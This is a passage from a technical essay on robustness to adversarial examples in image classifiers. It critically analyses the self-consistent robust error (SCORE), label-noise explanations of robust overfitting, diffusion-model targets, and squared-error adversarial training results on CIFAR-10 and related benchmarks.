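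They measure the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two label distributions. The expected share of wrong labels is at least the average distance between the assigned and true label distributions. In the two-input example, an attacker who swaps a and b creates a mismatch of 0.3 at each input, so at least 30% of the copied labels would be wrong on average, even though label 1 is the most likely label at both inputs.

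Dong and colleagues give a similar example, in which an attack reduces the true probability of each image's label from 1 to 0.9. The perturbed images all keep their original labels, but about 10% of them would get a different label if someone labeled them again. This small distortion adds up because it affects every image in the training set.

Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the noise, which grows with the size of the perturbation ε and with the ambiguity of the original labels:

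noise ≥ (ε/2)·(1 − q)·(σ_m/L) − (ε²/4)·σ_M − a term that vanishes as the dataset grows.

Here q is the average true probability of the recorded label, L limits how fast the true distribution can change, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of the label probability near an image. The theorem assumes that σ_m is positive, but the proof also uses a point where the probability peaks at 1, and the curvature can't be positive there. This makes the exact formula less certain than the link between mismatch and noise, which does not depend on the assumption.

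Their experiments support the link indirectly. They used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. The new network clearly overfitted with perturbations of 16/255, but not without perturbations. Random Gaussian noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255, a size chosen to make the test error comparable, so the size of the perturbation alone can't explain the effect. But adversarial perturbations differ from random noise in more than their effect on the true label, and nobody measured the true label distribution of the perturbed images.

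Another sign appears when training continues for much longer. In a fairly large network, the robust test error fell again after about 1,000 passes through the data. In ordinary training, this second fall often requires a lot of label noise.

Dong and colleagues then tried to correct the labels. They trained one network adversarially and used its outputs on perturbed images as labels for a second network. They adjusted the confidence of these labels with a temperature setting and mixed in the original label with a small weight. The table gives results for a PreActResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255. "Best" is the point in training with the highest robust accuracy, and "last" is the end of training. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

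| Dataset | Labels for perturbed images | Clean accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Copied | 82.67% | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrected | 84.26% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Copied | 57.33% | 24.79% | 19.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrected | 58.80% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Copied | 47.72% | 17.20% | 15.40% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Corrected | 47.46% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

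The correction almost eliminated robust overfitting. On the two CIFAR datasets, it also raised clean and robust accuracy by about 1.5 points each, as one would expect if wrong targets had been lowering both. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy fell slightly.

These gains are small compared with the loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel's reference clean accuracy for an ordinary PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 is 72.92%. Adversarial training with copied labels loses about 15.6 points, and the corrected labels recover about a tenth of that loss.

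The correction is only partial because the network that supplies the new labels itself learned from copied labels. In the two-input example, such a network would output 0.75 at both points, which halves the mismatch from 0.3 to 0.15. Dong and colleagues prove that an adversarially trained network approximates the true distribution, but their bound allows an error at least as large as the greatest mismatch possible under the same assumptions. Labels closer to the true distribution might recover more of the lost accuracy.

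## The self-consistent robust error and local equivariance

Pang and colleagues' remedy is to let the target change along with the input. Their self-consistent robust error (SCORE) differs from the usual robust error in a single place:

R_Madry(θ) = average over x of [ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p_d(y|x) ‖ p_θ(y|x′) ) ]

R_SCORE(θ) = average over x of [ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p_d(y|x′) ‖ p_θ(y|x′) ) ].

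In both, the attacker picks the x′ in B(x) with the largest error. SCORE only replaces the target p_d(y|x) with p_d(y|x′).

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A network that reproduces the true distribution everywhere therefore has no error at any x′ and a SCORE of zero, while deviating from that distribution at any point the attacker can reach makes the SCORE positive. The definition is self-consistent in the sense that the true distribution minimizes it.

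In the earlier two-input example, where the attacker can swap a and b, the two definitions rank the same two models in opposite orders:

| Model's probability of label 1 | Ordinary KL error | Usual robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution (0.9 at a, 0.6 at b) | 0 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0.75 at both inputs | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.072 |

The constant model has a SCORE of 0.072 because the attacker can always move to a, where 0.75 is the worse fit.

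### What "equivariance" means here

Pang and colleagues call the new requirement local equivariance. The network's label distribution should match the true one at every x′ in B(x). This is equivalent to local invariance when the true distribution is constant across B(x).

The term "local equivariance" can mislead readers who know equivariance from mathematics. In mathematics, a function f is equivariant under a group of transformations if transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output, or f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in the group. For example, if a program outlines the cat in a photograph, shifting the photograph ten pixels to the left should shift the outline by the same amount. A function is invariant if its output stays the same, as the label "cat" should when the photograph shifts.

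Local equivariance has no such rule for transforming the output. The perturbations in B(x) don't form a group either, since two changes of 8/255 can add up to 16/255, which exceeds the limit. Testing local equivariance also requires knowing p_d(y|x′), whereas anyone can test the outlining program on an unlabeled photograph by comparing its two outputs. "Pointwise accuracy within B(x)" would be a plainer name for local equivariance.

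Results about one kind of equivariance therefore need not apply to the other. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* cites a finding by Kamath and co-authors that training a network for equivariance reduces its adversarial robustness. That finding concerns transformations such as rotations, so it isn't evidence against SCORE.

Pang and colleagues add that B(x) can be any set under their definition, such as all images with a similar meaning to x. The true distribution has zero SCORE however large B(x) is, whereas the usual loss needs a small B(x). If an attacker could replace any CIFAR-10 image with any other, the best output under the usual loss would be 10% for each of the ten labels, whatever the image. The best output under SCORE would still be the true distribution. But a larger B(x) requires a true distribution at many more points.

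### Counting errors under SCORE

To evaluate a network, Pang and colleagues replace the divergences with a count of wrong labels, which they call the 0-1 version. The usual robust error then becomes the original-label error, and SCORE becomes the perturbed-point error, with the most likely label treated as correct in both. The two errors are equal under the margin condition. Pang and colleagues accept that condition, so they keep the standard benchmark and test their networks with AutoAttack.

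If the margin condition holds, switching to SCORE doesn't change the measured robust accuracy of any existing network, and the gaps in clean accuracy on the leaderboards remain. SCORE can then reduce the trade-off only by improving how networks are trained.

It also means that the usual count of errors was already self-consistent. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) contains a short proof for squared loss that also works for counting errors. If the optimal predictor gives the same output throughout B(x), an attacker can't increase its loss, so its robust loss equals its ordinary loss. Any other predictor's robust loss is at least its own ordinary loss, which is at least the optimal predictor's. The optimal predictor is therefore best on both measures, given unlimited data. The proof's assumption is the margin condition when the outputs are labels, but when they are whole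 distributions it is local invariance, the stronger assumption that Pang and colleagues reject.

### Agreement by stipulation

One objection is that SCORE reconciles robustness with accuracy by defining them to be nearly the same thing. Suppose data occur everywhere an attacker can reach. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing the ordinary error already produces the true distribution at all those points, so SCORE is zero as well. In the two-input example, ordinary training would produce 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b without any simulated attacks. On this view, the reconciliation follows from the definition, and we learn nothing from it about images or networks.

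The objection is right about the ideal case, but the two errors differ for imperfect networks, because one is an average and the other uses the worst point within the attacker's reach. For example, an attacker might be able to turn any of 100 equally likely inputs into any other. Network A matches the true distribution exactly at 99 of them and has a KL divergence of 0.5 at the other one. Network B has a KL divergence of 0.02 at all 100.

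| Network | Ordinary KL error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If these are the only two networks available, the more accurate one is less robust even under SCORE. SCORE therefore measures something that accuracy doesn't, but this difference also means that a trade-off can return whenever no available network matches the true distribution.

Pang and colleagues' answer also relies on the imperfect case. They acknowledge that a shortage of training data can cause a trade-off under SCORE, but say it should disappear with more data because SCORE's minimizer is the true distribution. More data would not remove the trade-off under the usual loss, whose minimizer is generally a different distribution. They also argue that searching for the worst x′ extracts more information from a small sample than ordinary training does.

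To illustrate this, they repeated their one-dimensional simulation with six training pairs instead of 60,000, training separate networks with the ordinary error, the usual robust error and SCORE as the loss. They report that SCORE made better use of the six samples while keeping the true distribution as its target, though both SCORE and the ordinary error still fell short because the sample was small.

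The comparison gives SCORE an important advantage in training data. The attacker in this simulation can move an input by up to 1 in either direction, and Pang and colleagues assumed that the training algorithm had access to the true distribution. SCORE training could therefore use the correct target anywhere in six intervals of length 2, while ordinary training used only the six original inputs. The additional targets might account for the whole improvement. One could check this by training a fourth network with the ordinary loss on random points from the same intervals, again with their true distributions. If it did as well as the SCORE network, the search for the worst point would have contributed nothing.

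These additional targets are unknown for real images. Pang and colleagues avoid needing them in training by minimizing an upper bound on a version of SCORE. The bound uses only the distribution at x, but it still requires that a true distribution exist at x′.

### Perturbed images where no data occur

A more serious objection to that assumption is that the true distribution at x′ is undefined if x′ never occurs naturally. The distribution gives the probability of each label among naturally occurring inputs equal to x′. If there are no such inputs, each probability is zero divided by zero, and SCORE has no target.

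Natural images seem to occupy very little of the space of possible images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that the images in each CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 dimensions, out of the 3,072 that the pixel values allow. Their method, which uses the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbors, tends to underestimate the dimension when samples are limited. But the estimate would have to be more than 150 times too low for natural images to fill the space. A 20-dimensional surface has no volume in a 3,072-dimensional space, just as a flat sheet has none in a room, so nearly all of B(x) would lie off it. (Camera noise may give other images a tiny positive probability. The target would then exist in principle, but there would be no data from which to estimate it.)

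Attacks also seem to push images off this surface, which researchers call the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. It also constructed adversarial examples that stay on an approximation of the manifold, and concluded that robustness to these is essentially the same as generalization, meaning accuracy on new natural inputs. *GeoDetect* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. Its theory assumes that attacked inputs leave the manifold, so its measurements are more informative. They show attacked images moving in directions that clean images rarely use, though in the model's internal representation rather than in pixel space.

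This and the stipulation objection together pose a problem for SCORE. Robustness under SCORE is close to ordinary accuracy on the manifold. Most attacks probably go off the manifold, where the data don't determine what the network should output, so someone has to add a rule that does.

People could supply the missing target by labeling perturbed images. If 100 people looked at x′ and 85 chose "cat", the target would be 85% cat. The target would then be a distribution of human judgments instead of the population distribution, and human judgments are arguably what matters for images. But adversarial training creates new perturbed images at every step, far too many to label.

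Another option is to copy the target from the nearest natural input. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri did this for two labels in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021). Their ideal classifier gives the most likely label wherever data occur and the label of the nearest such point everywhere else. They proved that it is as accurate as the Bayes-optimal classifier even when an attacker can move each x to any point that is closer to x than to every input with the opposite most likely label or a tie. They also proved that no classifier with the same accuracy can be robust over larger regions around every input. The k-nearest-neighbors method, which takes a vote among the k closest training points, approaches this ideal if k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of training points, but not too fast.

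Their result has no trade-off because the protected region shrinks near a change of label. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the most likely label changes at 0.5. An input at 0.6 is protected against moves down to 0.55 but no further. A benchmark, by contrast, applies the same limit to every image.

Extending their rule from labels to distributions would give SCORE a target everywhere, but it would also bring SCORE closer to the usual loss. If x′ is within ε of x, the natural input nearest to x′ is at most ε from x′, and so at most 2ε from x. If all natural images were more than 2ε apart, that nearest input would always be x, so the target would be p_d(y|x) throughout B(x), which is local invariance. The two definitions would differ only if the true distribution varied among natural images within 2ε of each other.

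Adding noise to the data gives a smoother rule. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that noise gives every possible image a positive probability density. The label distribution of the noisy data is then defined everywhere, but it depends on the amount of noise, which the data don't determine. Suppose a is at 0 and b is at 1 on a line, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. At 0.25, the target probability of label 1 is 0.82, a reasonable value between 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b. But at a itself the target is 0.86 instead of 0.9, so a network that matches the noisy distribution no longer matches the true one. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the target at both points is almost exactly 0.9, and the rule amounts to copying from the nearest input.

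A fourth possibility is the label correction by Dong and colleagues, in which the target is mostly another network's prediction at x′ (80% on CIFAR-10) and the rest is the original label. They chose this share by perturbing validation images, keeping the original labels, and measuring how well the targets fit those labels. Their proof that such a network approximates the true distribution assumes that the distribution exists at x′ and changes only gradually. These assumptions tie the target at x′ to the data nearby, as the nearest-input rule does.

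### The same idea for graphs

A true distribution exists at every perturbed input if researchers generate the data themselves from a suitable model. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) used this to redefine robustness for graphs in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, building on an earlier redefinition by Suggala and co-authors. A graph here is a network of items, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The task is to classify an item from its own features and its links, and the attacker adds or removes a few links.

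Under their definition, an attack succeeds only if it changes the classifier's prediction while the most likely class stays the same. They also count the opposite mistake, over-robustness, where the most likely class changes but the prediction does not. No attack can change a constant classifier's prediction, but the classifier is over-robust wherever the most likely class changes.

Their synthetic graphs had 1,000 items in two classes, and items of the same class were about four times as likely to be linked. Every possible graph has a positive probability under this model, so the Bayes-optimal classifier is defined for all of them. In one setting, the features alone allowed 68.4% accuracy, and the features and links together allowed 91.7%. Adding one link to an item of the other class changed the most likely class for 9.1% of test items, and adding three changed it for 46.8%. When the number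 of added links was two more than the item's original number of links, the most likely class changed for 99.4%. The margin condition fails here, even though graph researchers commonly allow these perturbations.

All the graph neural networks tested were over-robust. For one standard design, in a setting with less informative features, 30.3% of the robustness measured in the usual way came from the model keeping its prediction after the most likely class had changed. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, reduced this to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy. Against a stronger attack, the figure without label propagation was 11.4%.

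Gosch and colleagues also proved that there is no trade-off under their definition when classifying a newly added item. Their objective adds to the clean error a weighted penalty for successful attacks and over-robustness, both judged against the Bayes-optimal classifier. That classifier has the lowest possible clean error and no penalty, so any other minimizer must have equally low clean error. The stipulation objection applies to this proof as much as to SCORE, and the proof also requires that the network be able to represent the Bayes-optimal classifier.

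Their redefinition changes the evaluation, whereas SCORE leaves it unchanged under the margin condition. With strong attacks, the networks ranked the same as under the usual definition, but with weak attacks the ranking could change considerably. The true distribution is unknown for real graphs, so there they could look only for indirect signs of over-robustness. In a citation dataset, the typical prediction for a paper with a single link stayed the same after more than ten changes to its links.

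## From the new definition to a squared-error loss

The true label distribution is unknown for photographs too, so Pang and colleagues can't train an image classifier on SCORE as they define it. They train on a squared-error version of the usual loss instead, and they justify this with theorems that relate the usual robust error to SCORE.

### Why SCORE is hard to minimize directly

Under the usual loss, the target stays at p_d(y|x) while the attacker searches B(x). Only the network's output changes with x′, so the gradient that guides the attack comes entirely from the network. Under SCORE the target changes too. The gradient of the KL divergence at x′ is

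Σ p_d(y|x′) · [ −∇ log p_θ(y|x′) + ∇ log p_d(y|x′) · ( log p_d(y|x′) − log p_θ(y|x′) ) ], summed over all labels y,

where ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to each pixel value. The network supplies ∇ log p_θ(y|x′). The other gradient, ∇ log p_d(y|x′), describes how the true probability of a label changes as the image changes. A dataset contains samples from the population but no formula to differentiate.

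The probabilities p_d(y|x′) are missing as well. The recorded label can stand in for p_d(y|x) because it is a random draw from that distribution, but no such draw exists for x′.

Bayes' theorem suggests a way to estimate the missing gradient:

∇ log p_d(y|x) = ∇ log p_d(x|y) − ∇ log p_d(x).

The terms on the right are the gradients of two log densities, one for images with label y and one for all images. Statisticians call such a gradient a score, and the name SCORE alludes to this. Score-based generative models estimate scores by learning to remove noise from images. Pang and colleagues tried one called NCSN++, whose scores were good enough to generate high-quality images but varied too much to be useful in training a classifier. They dropped the approach, though they call it "promising and principled".

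The subtraction may be part of the problem. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) used the same formula with diffusion models, a closely related kind of image generator, and noted that the two scores are almost identical at low noise levels. The difference between two nearly equal estimates can easily be mostly estimation error.

### Bounding SCORE with the usual error

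Pang and colleagues avoid the missing gradient by replacing KL divergence with a distance D between label distributions. Unlike KL divergence, a distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from P to Q through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. One example is the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.

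Let R_Madry and R_SCORE now be the usual robust error and SCORE with D in place of KL divergence, and let

C = average over x of [ max over x′ in B(x) of D( p_d(y|x), p_d(y|x′) ) ].

C measures how much the true distribution varies within the attacker's reach. It doesn't depend on the network, and it is also the usual robust error of the true distribution itself. Theorem 1 states that, for any network,

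|R_Madry − C| ≤ R_SCORE ≤ R_Madry + C.

The proof applies the triangle inequality to three distributions: the truth at x, the truth at x′ and the network's output at x′. The distance from the truth at x′ to the output is at most the distance between the two truths plus the distance from the truth at x to the output. Taking the maximum over x′ and averaging over x gives the upper bound. Bounding the other two distances in the same way gives R_Madry ≤ R_SCORE + C and C ≤ R_Madry + R_SCORE, which together make up the lower bound.

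In the two-input example, the true probability of label 1 is 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b. The ℓ1 distance between the two label distributions is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so C is 0.6.

| Model's probability of label 1 | Usual error | SCORE | Upper bound on SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution (0.9 at a, 0.6 at b) | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Halfway (0.825 at a, 0.675 at b) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 0.75 at both inputs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
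| 0.5 at both inputs | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Since C is constant, minimizing the upper bound is the same as minimizing the usual error. The true distribution has the highest upper bound in the table, although its SCORE is zero. Moving from the truth toward 0.75 lowers the usual error and raises SCORE by the same amount. In general, SCORE is at least C − R_Madry, which becomes positive once the usual error falls below C and grows as the error falls further.

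Pang and colleagues compare their approach with variational learning, which also optimizes a bound in place of an intractable quantity. In variational learning, the gap between the bound and that quantity can shrink to zero as the approximation improves, but here the gap at the true distribution is 2C regardless of training.

Minimizing the bound can still help a network that is far from the truth. Suppose the most likely label of every CIFAR-10 image has a true probability of 95%, and an attacker can lower this to 85%. If no other label loses probability, C is 0.2. With corrected labels, the small CIFAR-10 network of Dong and colleagues still misclassified about 51% of test images under attack. At most about 5 points of that could come from images whose recorded label was not the most likely one. On each of the other misclassified images, the network gave the most likely label a probability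 of 50% or less, which is an ℓ1 error of at least 0.9. Its usual error would then be at least 0.4, twice C, and by Theorem 1 its SCORE would be at least 0.2. The 95% and 85% are guesses, but if they are roughly right, this network's usual error on test images is still well above the level at which it would be too low for the network to match the truth.

### From distances to squared error

Plain distances trained poorly in practice, which Pang and colleagues attribute to their being "sublinear". Theorem 2 therefore extends the bound to φ(D), where φ is any increasing convex function. If R^φ_Madry is the usual robust error with φ(D) in place of D, then

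|R_SCORE − C| ≤ φ⁻¹( R^φ_Madry ).

Theorem 1 implies that |R_SCORE − C| is at most R_Madry. Because φ is increasing, the same x′ maximizes D and φ(D). Because φ is also convex, Jensen's inequality gives φ(R_Madry) ≤ R^φ_Madry. Applying φ⁻¹ to both sides gives R_Madry ≤ φ⁻¹(R^φ_Madry), which completes the proof.

If D is Euclidean distance and φ is the squaring function, φ(D) is the squared error. In the two-input example, C is 0.424 in Euclidean distance. The constant output of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.045, whose square root is 0.212. By the theorem, its SCORE is between 0.212 and 0.636, and the actual value is 0.212. The true distribution has a squared error of 0.18, so by the theorem its SCORE is between 0 and 0.849.

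By Theorem 2, SCORE approaches C as the training loss approaches zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that a low loss means a low SCORE.

Nor do the theorems single out squared error. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, qualifies too, because its square root is a distance. Even KL divergence, which isn't a function of any distance, gives a bound of the same kind through Pinsker's inequality, which states that half the squared ℓ1 distance is never more than the KL divergence. Pang and colleagues use it to show that, with SCORE and C in ℓ1 distance and R_Madry in its original KL form,

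|R_SCORE − C| ≤ √( 2 · R_Madry ).

So the loss that researchers were already using also bounds SCORE. Squared error has a small theoretical advantage over KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality implies that the squared error between two label distributions never exceeds their KL divergence, so squared error bounds the Euclidean version of SCORE at least as tightly. But Pang and colleagues avoid KL divergence mainly because it contains the logarithm of the network's probability, which may concentrate its gradients on examples the network has not yet learned.

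Written out, the new training loss is

average over x of [ max over x′ in B(x) of ‖ p_d(y|x) − p_θ(y|x′) ‖² ],

with the recorded label standing in for p_d(y|x). The target at x′ is still the distribution at x, so the loss asks for local invariance, just as the KL version does. An experiment that replaces KL divergence with squared error compares two ways of measuring the distance to the same target. It may reveal which loss trains better networks, but it doesn't directly test whether local equivariance would reduce the trade-off.

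### Stopping near C

Pang and colleagues recognize that the loss can be minimized too far, and they address this by stopping training early, when the usual error is close to C. In their one-dimensional simulation, trained with Euclidean distance, C was about 0.12. SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 steps, then began to rise once the usual error dropped below 0.12, even as the usual error kept falling. With KL divergence, SCORE also began to rise when the usual error reached about C, with both measured in KL divergence. They suggest, without calling it conclusive, that this explains robust overfitting and why early stopping helps against it.

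Nobody knows C for photographs. Computing it requires the true distribution at x′, and anyone who had that could minimize SCORE directly and wouldn't need a stopping rule. The usual error is also unknown, because it compares the network with p_d(y|x) and the dataset has only one label for each image. Treating the recorded labels as certain doesn't help, because if every image had a certain label that stayed the same throughout B(x), C would be zero and there would be no reason to stop. Pang and colleagues instead keep the version of the network with the highest accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack on held-out images, which is sensible but doesn't involve C.

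Even a known C would not be a reliable signal, because a usual error equal to C is necessary for a SCORE of zero but not sufficient. In the two-input example, a network that outputs 0.45 at both inputs has a usual ℓ1 error of exactly 0.6, yet it predicts the wrong label everywhere and has a SCORE of 0.9. If a network starts with an output of 0.5 everywhere, its error is already below C, so the rule would stop training immediately with a SCORE of 0.8. Further training to an output of 0.75 would reduce the SCORE to 0.3. This particular failure is unlikely on CIFAR-10, where an untrained network gives each of ten labels about 10%, so its starting error is probably far above C.

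The explanation of robust overfitting has another weakness. Robust overfitting concerns mistakes on attacked test images, but the simulation shows a rise in the distance between two distributions. It also uses so much data that training and test error should hardly differ. In the example, moving from the true distribution to 0.75 raises SCORE from 0 to 0.3 but leaves robust accuracy at 75%.

Dong and colleagues also blame the copied labels. They attribute the extra mistakes to limited data, which makes a network that fits noisy labels vary more from one training set to another. They found that overfitting depends on the size of the perturbation and on data quality, which they varied by training only on the images that a group of networks classified most confidently. Both explanations are compatible with these results, since smaller perturbations and clearer images should reduce both C and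 the label noise. The second fall in test error after very long training fits the label-noise explanation better, because it is hard to see why further training would help if the problem were only that the usual error had dropped below C.

### Whether two losses that bound each other have the same minimizer

The theorems so far concern the loss of Mądry and colleagues, but Pang and colleagues also use TRADES, which adds to the clean loss a penalty, weighted by β, for changes in the network's output. Theorem 3 links the two. For any distance D and any β of at least 1,

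R_Madry ≤ R_TRADES ≤ (1 + 2β) · R_Madry.

Both inequalities come from the triangle inequality, this time applied to the truth at x and the network's outputs at x and x′. Pang and colleagues conclude that the two losses are equivalent, meaning they "induce the same topology of loss landscapes", and that results for one hold similarly for the other.

If one of these losses approaches zero, the other must too. But when the lowest possible loss is above zero, the two may have different minimizers, even though each bounds the other. The lowest possible loss is above zero whenever the true distribution varies between inputs with overlapping perturbation sets. With β = 6, the TRADES loss can be anywhere from 1 to 13 times the other loss.

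A small change to the two-input example gives a case where the minimizers differ. Suppose that a and b are too far apart for the attacker to turn one into the other, but that the attacker can turn either into a midpoint m, where no data occur. With ℓ1 distance and β = 6, the losses are:

| Model's probability of label 1 | Mądry loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at a, 0.75 at m, 0.6 at b | 0.3 | 1.8 |
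| 0.75 at all three | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The minimum of either loss is 0.3. The first model is exactly right at both inputs that occur and minimizes the Mądry loss, but its TRADES loss is six times the minimum. For any β above 1, only models with the same output at all three points minimize the TRADES loss.

Reducing β can move the minimizer of TRADES away from that of the loss of Mądry and colleagues, although Pang and colleagues also infer from Theorem 3 that a smaller β brings the two losses closer. A smaller β does narrow the range between the bounds. But in the original two-input example with squared error, TRADES is lowest at outputs of 0.75 + u and 0.75 − u, where u = 0.15/(1 + 4β). With β = 6 these are 0.756 and 0.744, and with β = 1 they are 0.78 and 0.72. The Mądry version gives 0.75 at both inputs, so reducing β moves TRADES away from it and toward the true values. β therefore affects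 how strongly squared-error TRADES enforces local invariance, and an experiment that changes both β and the loss function confounds their effects.

### Estimating the missing target with generative models

Image generators have improved since Pang and colleagues gave up on estimated scores. Ganz and colleagues made the same subtraction usable by choosing a medium noise level, as too much noise gives gradients that have little to do with the image. They then trained classifiers on unperturbed images, with an extra loss that is lower when the classifier's gradients point in the same direction as the estimated ones. This resembles one part of local equivariance, because it trains the network so that its probabilities change around each image in the same direction as the true probabilities.

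On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 78.56% clean accuracy and 23.97% robust accuracy at 8/255. Ordinary training gave 93.61% clean and zero robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 82.49% and 37.59%. Matching the gradients made the network more robust without any attacks in training, but it reduced clean accuracy more than adversarial training did. A vision transformer, which usually needs a lot of data, improved on both measures, from 80.51% to 85.75% clean accuracy and from almost zero to 22.1% robust accuracy. Ganz and colleagues think the extra loss kept it from overfitting. Neither result shows whether a correct target would remove the trade-off, because the method matches the directions of the gradients but not their size, and takes them from noisy images.

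Other researchers estimate the probabilities themselves. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add noise to an image and have a diffusion model predict that noise once for each possible label. If E_y is the weighted average prediction error under label y, and all labels are equally common, then

p(y|x) = exp(−E_y) / Σ exp(−E_k), summed over all labels k.

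This formula is exact only if the prediction error fully accounts for the likelihood of the image under each label. Chen and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote SCORE, acknowledge that in practice it may not, and that the model's density estimates may be inaccurate. They therefore move the image toward a region where the diffusion model assigns higher likelihood before classifying it. This classifier reached 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained model at the time.

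In principle, these probabilities could serve as SCORE's target, but Chen and colleagues use them as the classifier itself. Their first step would also be a problem for a target, because it replaces x′ with a more natural image and the probabilities are then computed for that image. They also show that a diffusion model trained perfectly on a finite set of images would favor the label whose examples are closest to the input in Euclidean distance. In regions without data, this is much the same rule as copying from the nearest input.

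Classification only requires ranking the labels correctly, but SCORE requires correct probabilities. The version of the formula in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) also divides the error by the number of pixel values, 3,072 for a CIFAR image. This doesn't change which label is most likely, but unless the weights compensate, it turns a difference of 10 between two labels' errors from near certainty into almost even odds.

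*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) instead aligns a classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model during adversarial training, which consistently improved results. The diffusion model acts on the classifier's features and doesn't provide labels for perturbed images.

### Corrected labels that stay fixed or move

Softer labels are an easier substitute for the true distribution, but many of them still don't depend on x′. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) points out that TRADES already uses the network's prediction on the clean image as a soft label for the perturbed one. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) argues for using an ordinary network's prediction on the clean image as the label. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, includes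 a method that does change the label within B(x), but based on the perturbed image's distance from the original rather than on what it looks like.

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, use a single target for the whole neighborhood of an image x. They keep a running average of the network's parameters during training, take the averaged network's output at x, soften it, and mix in enough of the recorded label to keep that label the most probable. They justify the single target by observing that the outputs of robust networks change little under attack. But adversarial training had taught those networks to keep their outputs constant, so the observation is weak evidence that the true distribution is constant.

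Dong and colleagues, by contrast, take the label from another network's output at x′ itself. Both groups trained small ResNets and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255, so we can roughly compare a label that changes with x′ to one that stays fixed. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from ordinary adversarial training, measured at the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Moving target (Dong), clean | Moving target (Dong), robust | Fixed target (Wu), clean | Fixed target (Wu), robust |
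|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.59 | +1.70 | −0.11 | +1.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.47 | +1.57 | +0.29 | +1.92 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | −0.26 | +1.09 | +2.32 | +1.40 |

The gains in robust accuracy are similar. The moving target raised clean accuracy more on the two CIFAR datasets, and the fixed target raised it more on Tiny-ImageNet. Softening the labels may therefore account for much of the benefit, whether or not the target follows x′. Soft labels may help for a reason unrelated to the true distribution. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* proves a tighter limit on how abruptly the adversarial loss can change when the labels are soft, which should make training more stable. The two groups' training recipes and sources of labels also differ, so a better test of local equivariance would keep both the same and change only whether the labels are for x or x′.

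## What the squared-error experiments show

Pang and colleagues' experiments don't vary the target either, so they test the effect of training with squared error, not the effect of local equivariance. The share of the measured improvement that comes from the loss depends on what else differed between the runs.

### A small network without extra data

The most controlled comparison uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues trained it for 110 epochs against a 10-step PGD attack and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. They set β = 6 in TRADES for both losses. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

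| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | KL | 82.46 ± 0.41% | 48.39 ± 0.14% |
| Mądry | Squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14% | 49.41 ± 0.27% |
| Mądry | Squared error, clipped | 82.80 ± 0.16% | 49.63 ± 0.17% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47 ± 0.12% | 49.14 ± 0.16% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05% | 49.44 ± 0.35% |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75 ± 0.14% | 49.57 ± 0.28% |

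Clipping applies a threshold to the loss values, 0.4 for the Mądry loss and 0.3 for TRADES. The KL runs had no clipping, so it is fairer to compare them with the unclipped squared-error runs. Without clipping, squared error raised robust accuracy by 1.02 points with the Mądry loss and clean accuracy by 2.03 points with TRADES, both far more than the variation between runs. The other two changes, −0.33 and +0.30 points, could be chance.

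These look like two different benefits, but they may be the same one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with KL-based TRADES, lowering β from 5 to 3 added 2.1 points of clean accuracy and cost about 1 point of robust accuracy. The KL version could probably match squared error's clean accuracy in this way, and it would then be about 1.3 points behind in robust accuracy. So at roughly equal clean accuracy, squared error seems to be worth about one point of robust accuracy with either method. (This is a rough estimate, since Zhang and colleagues used a different training recipe and a weaker attack.)

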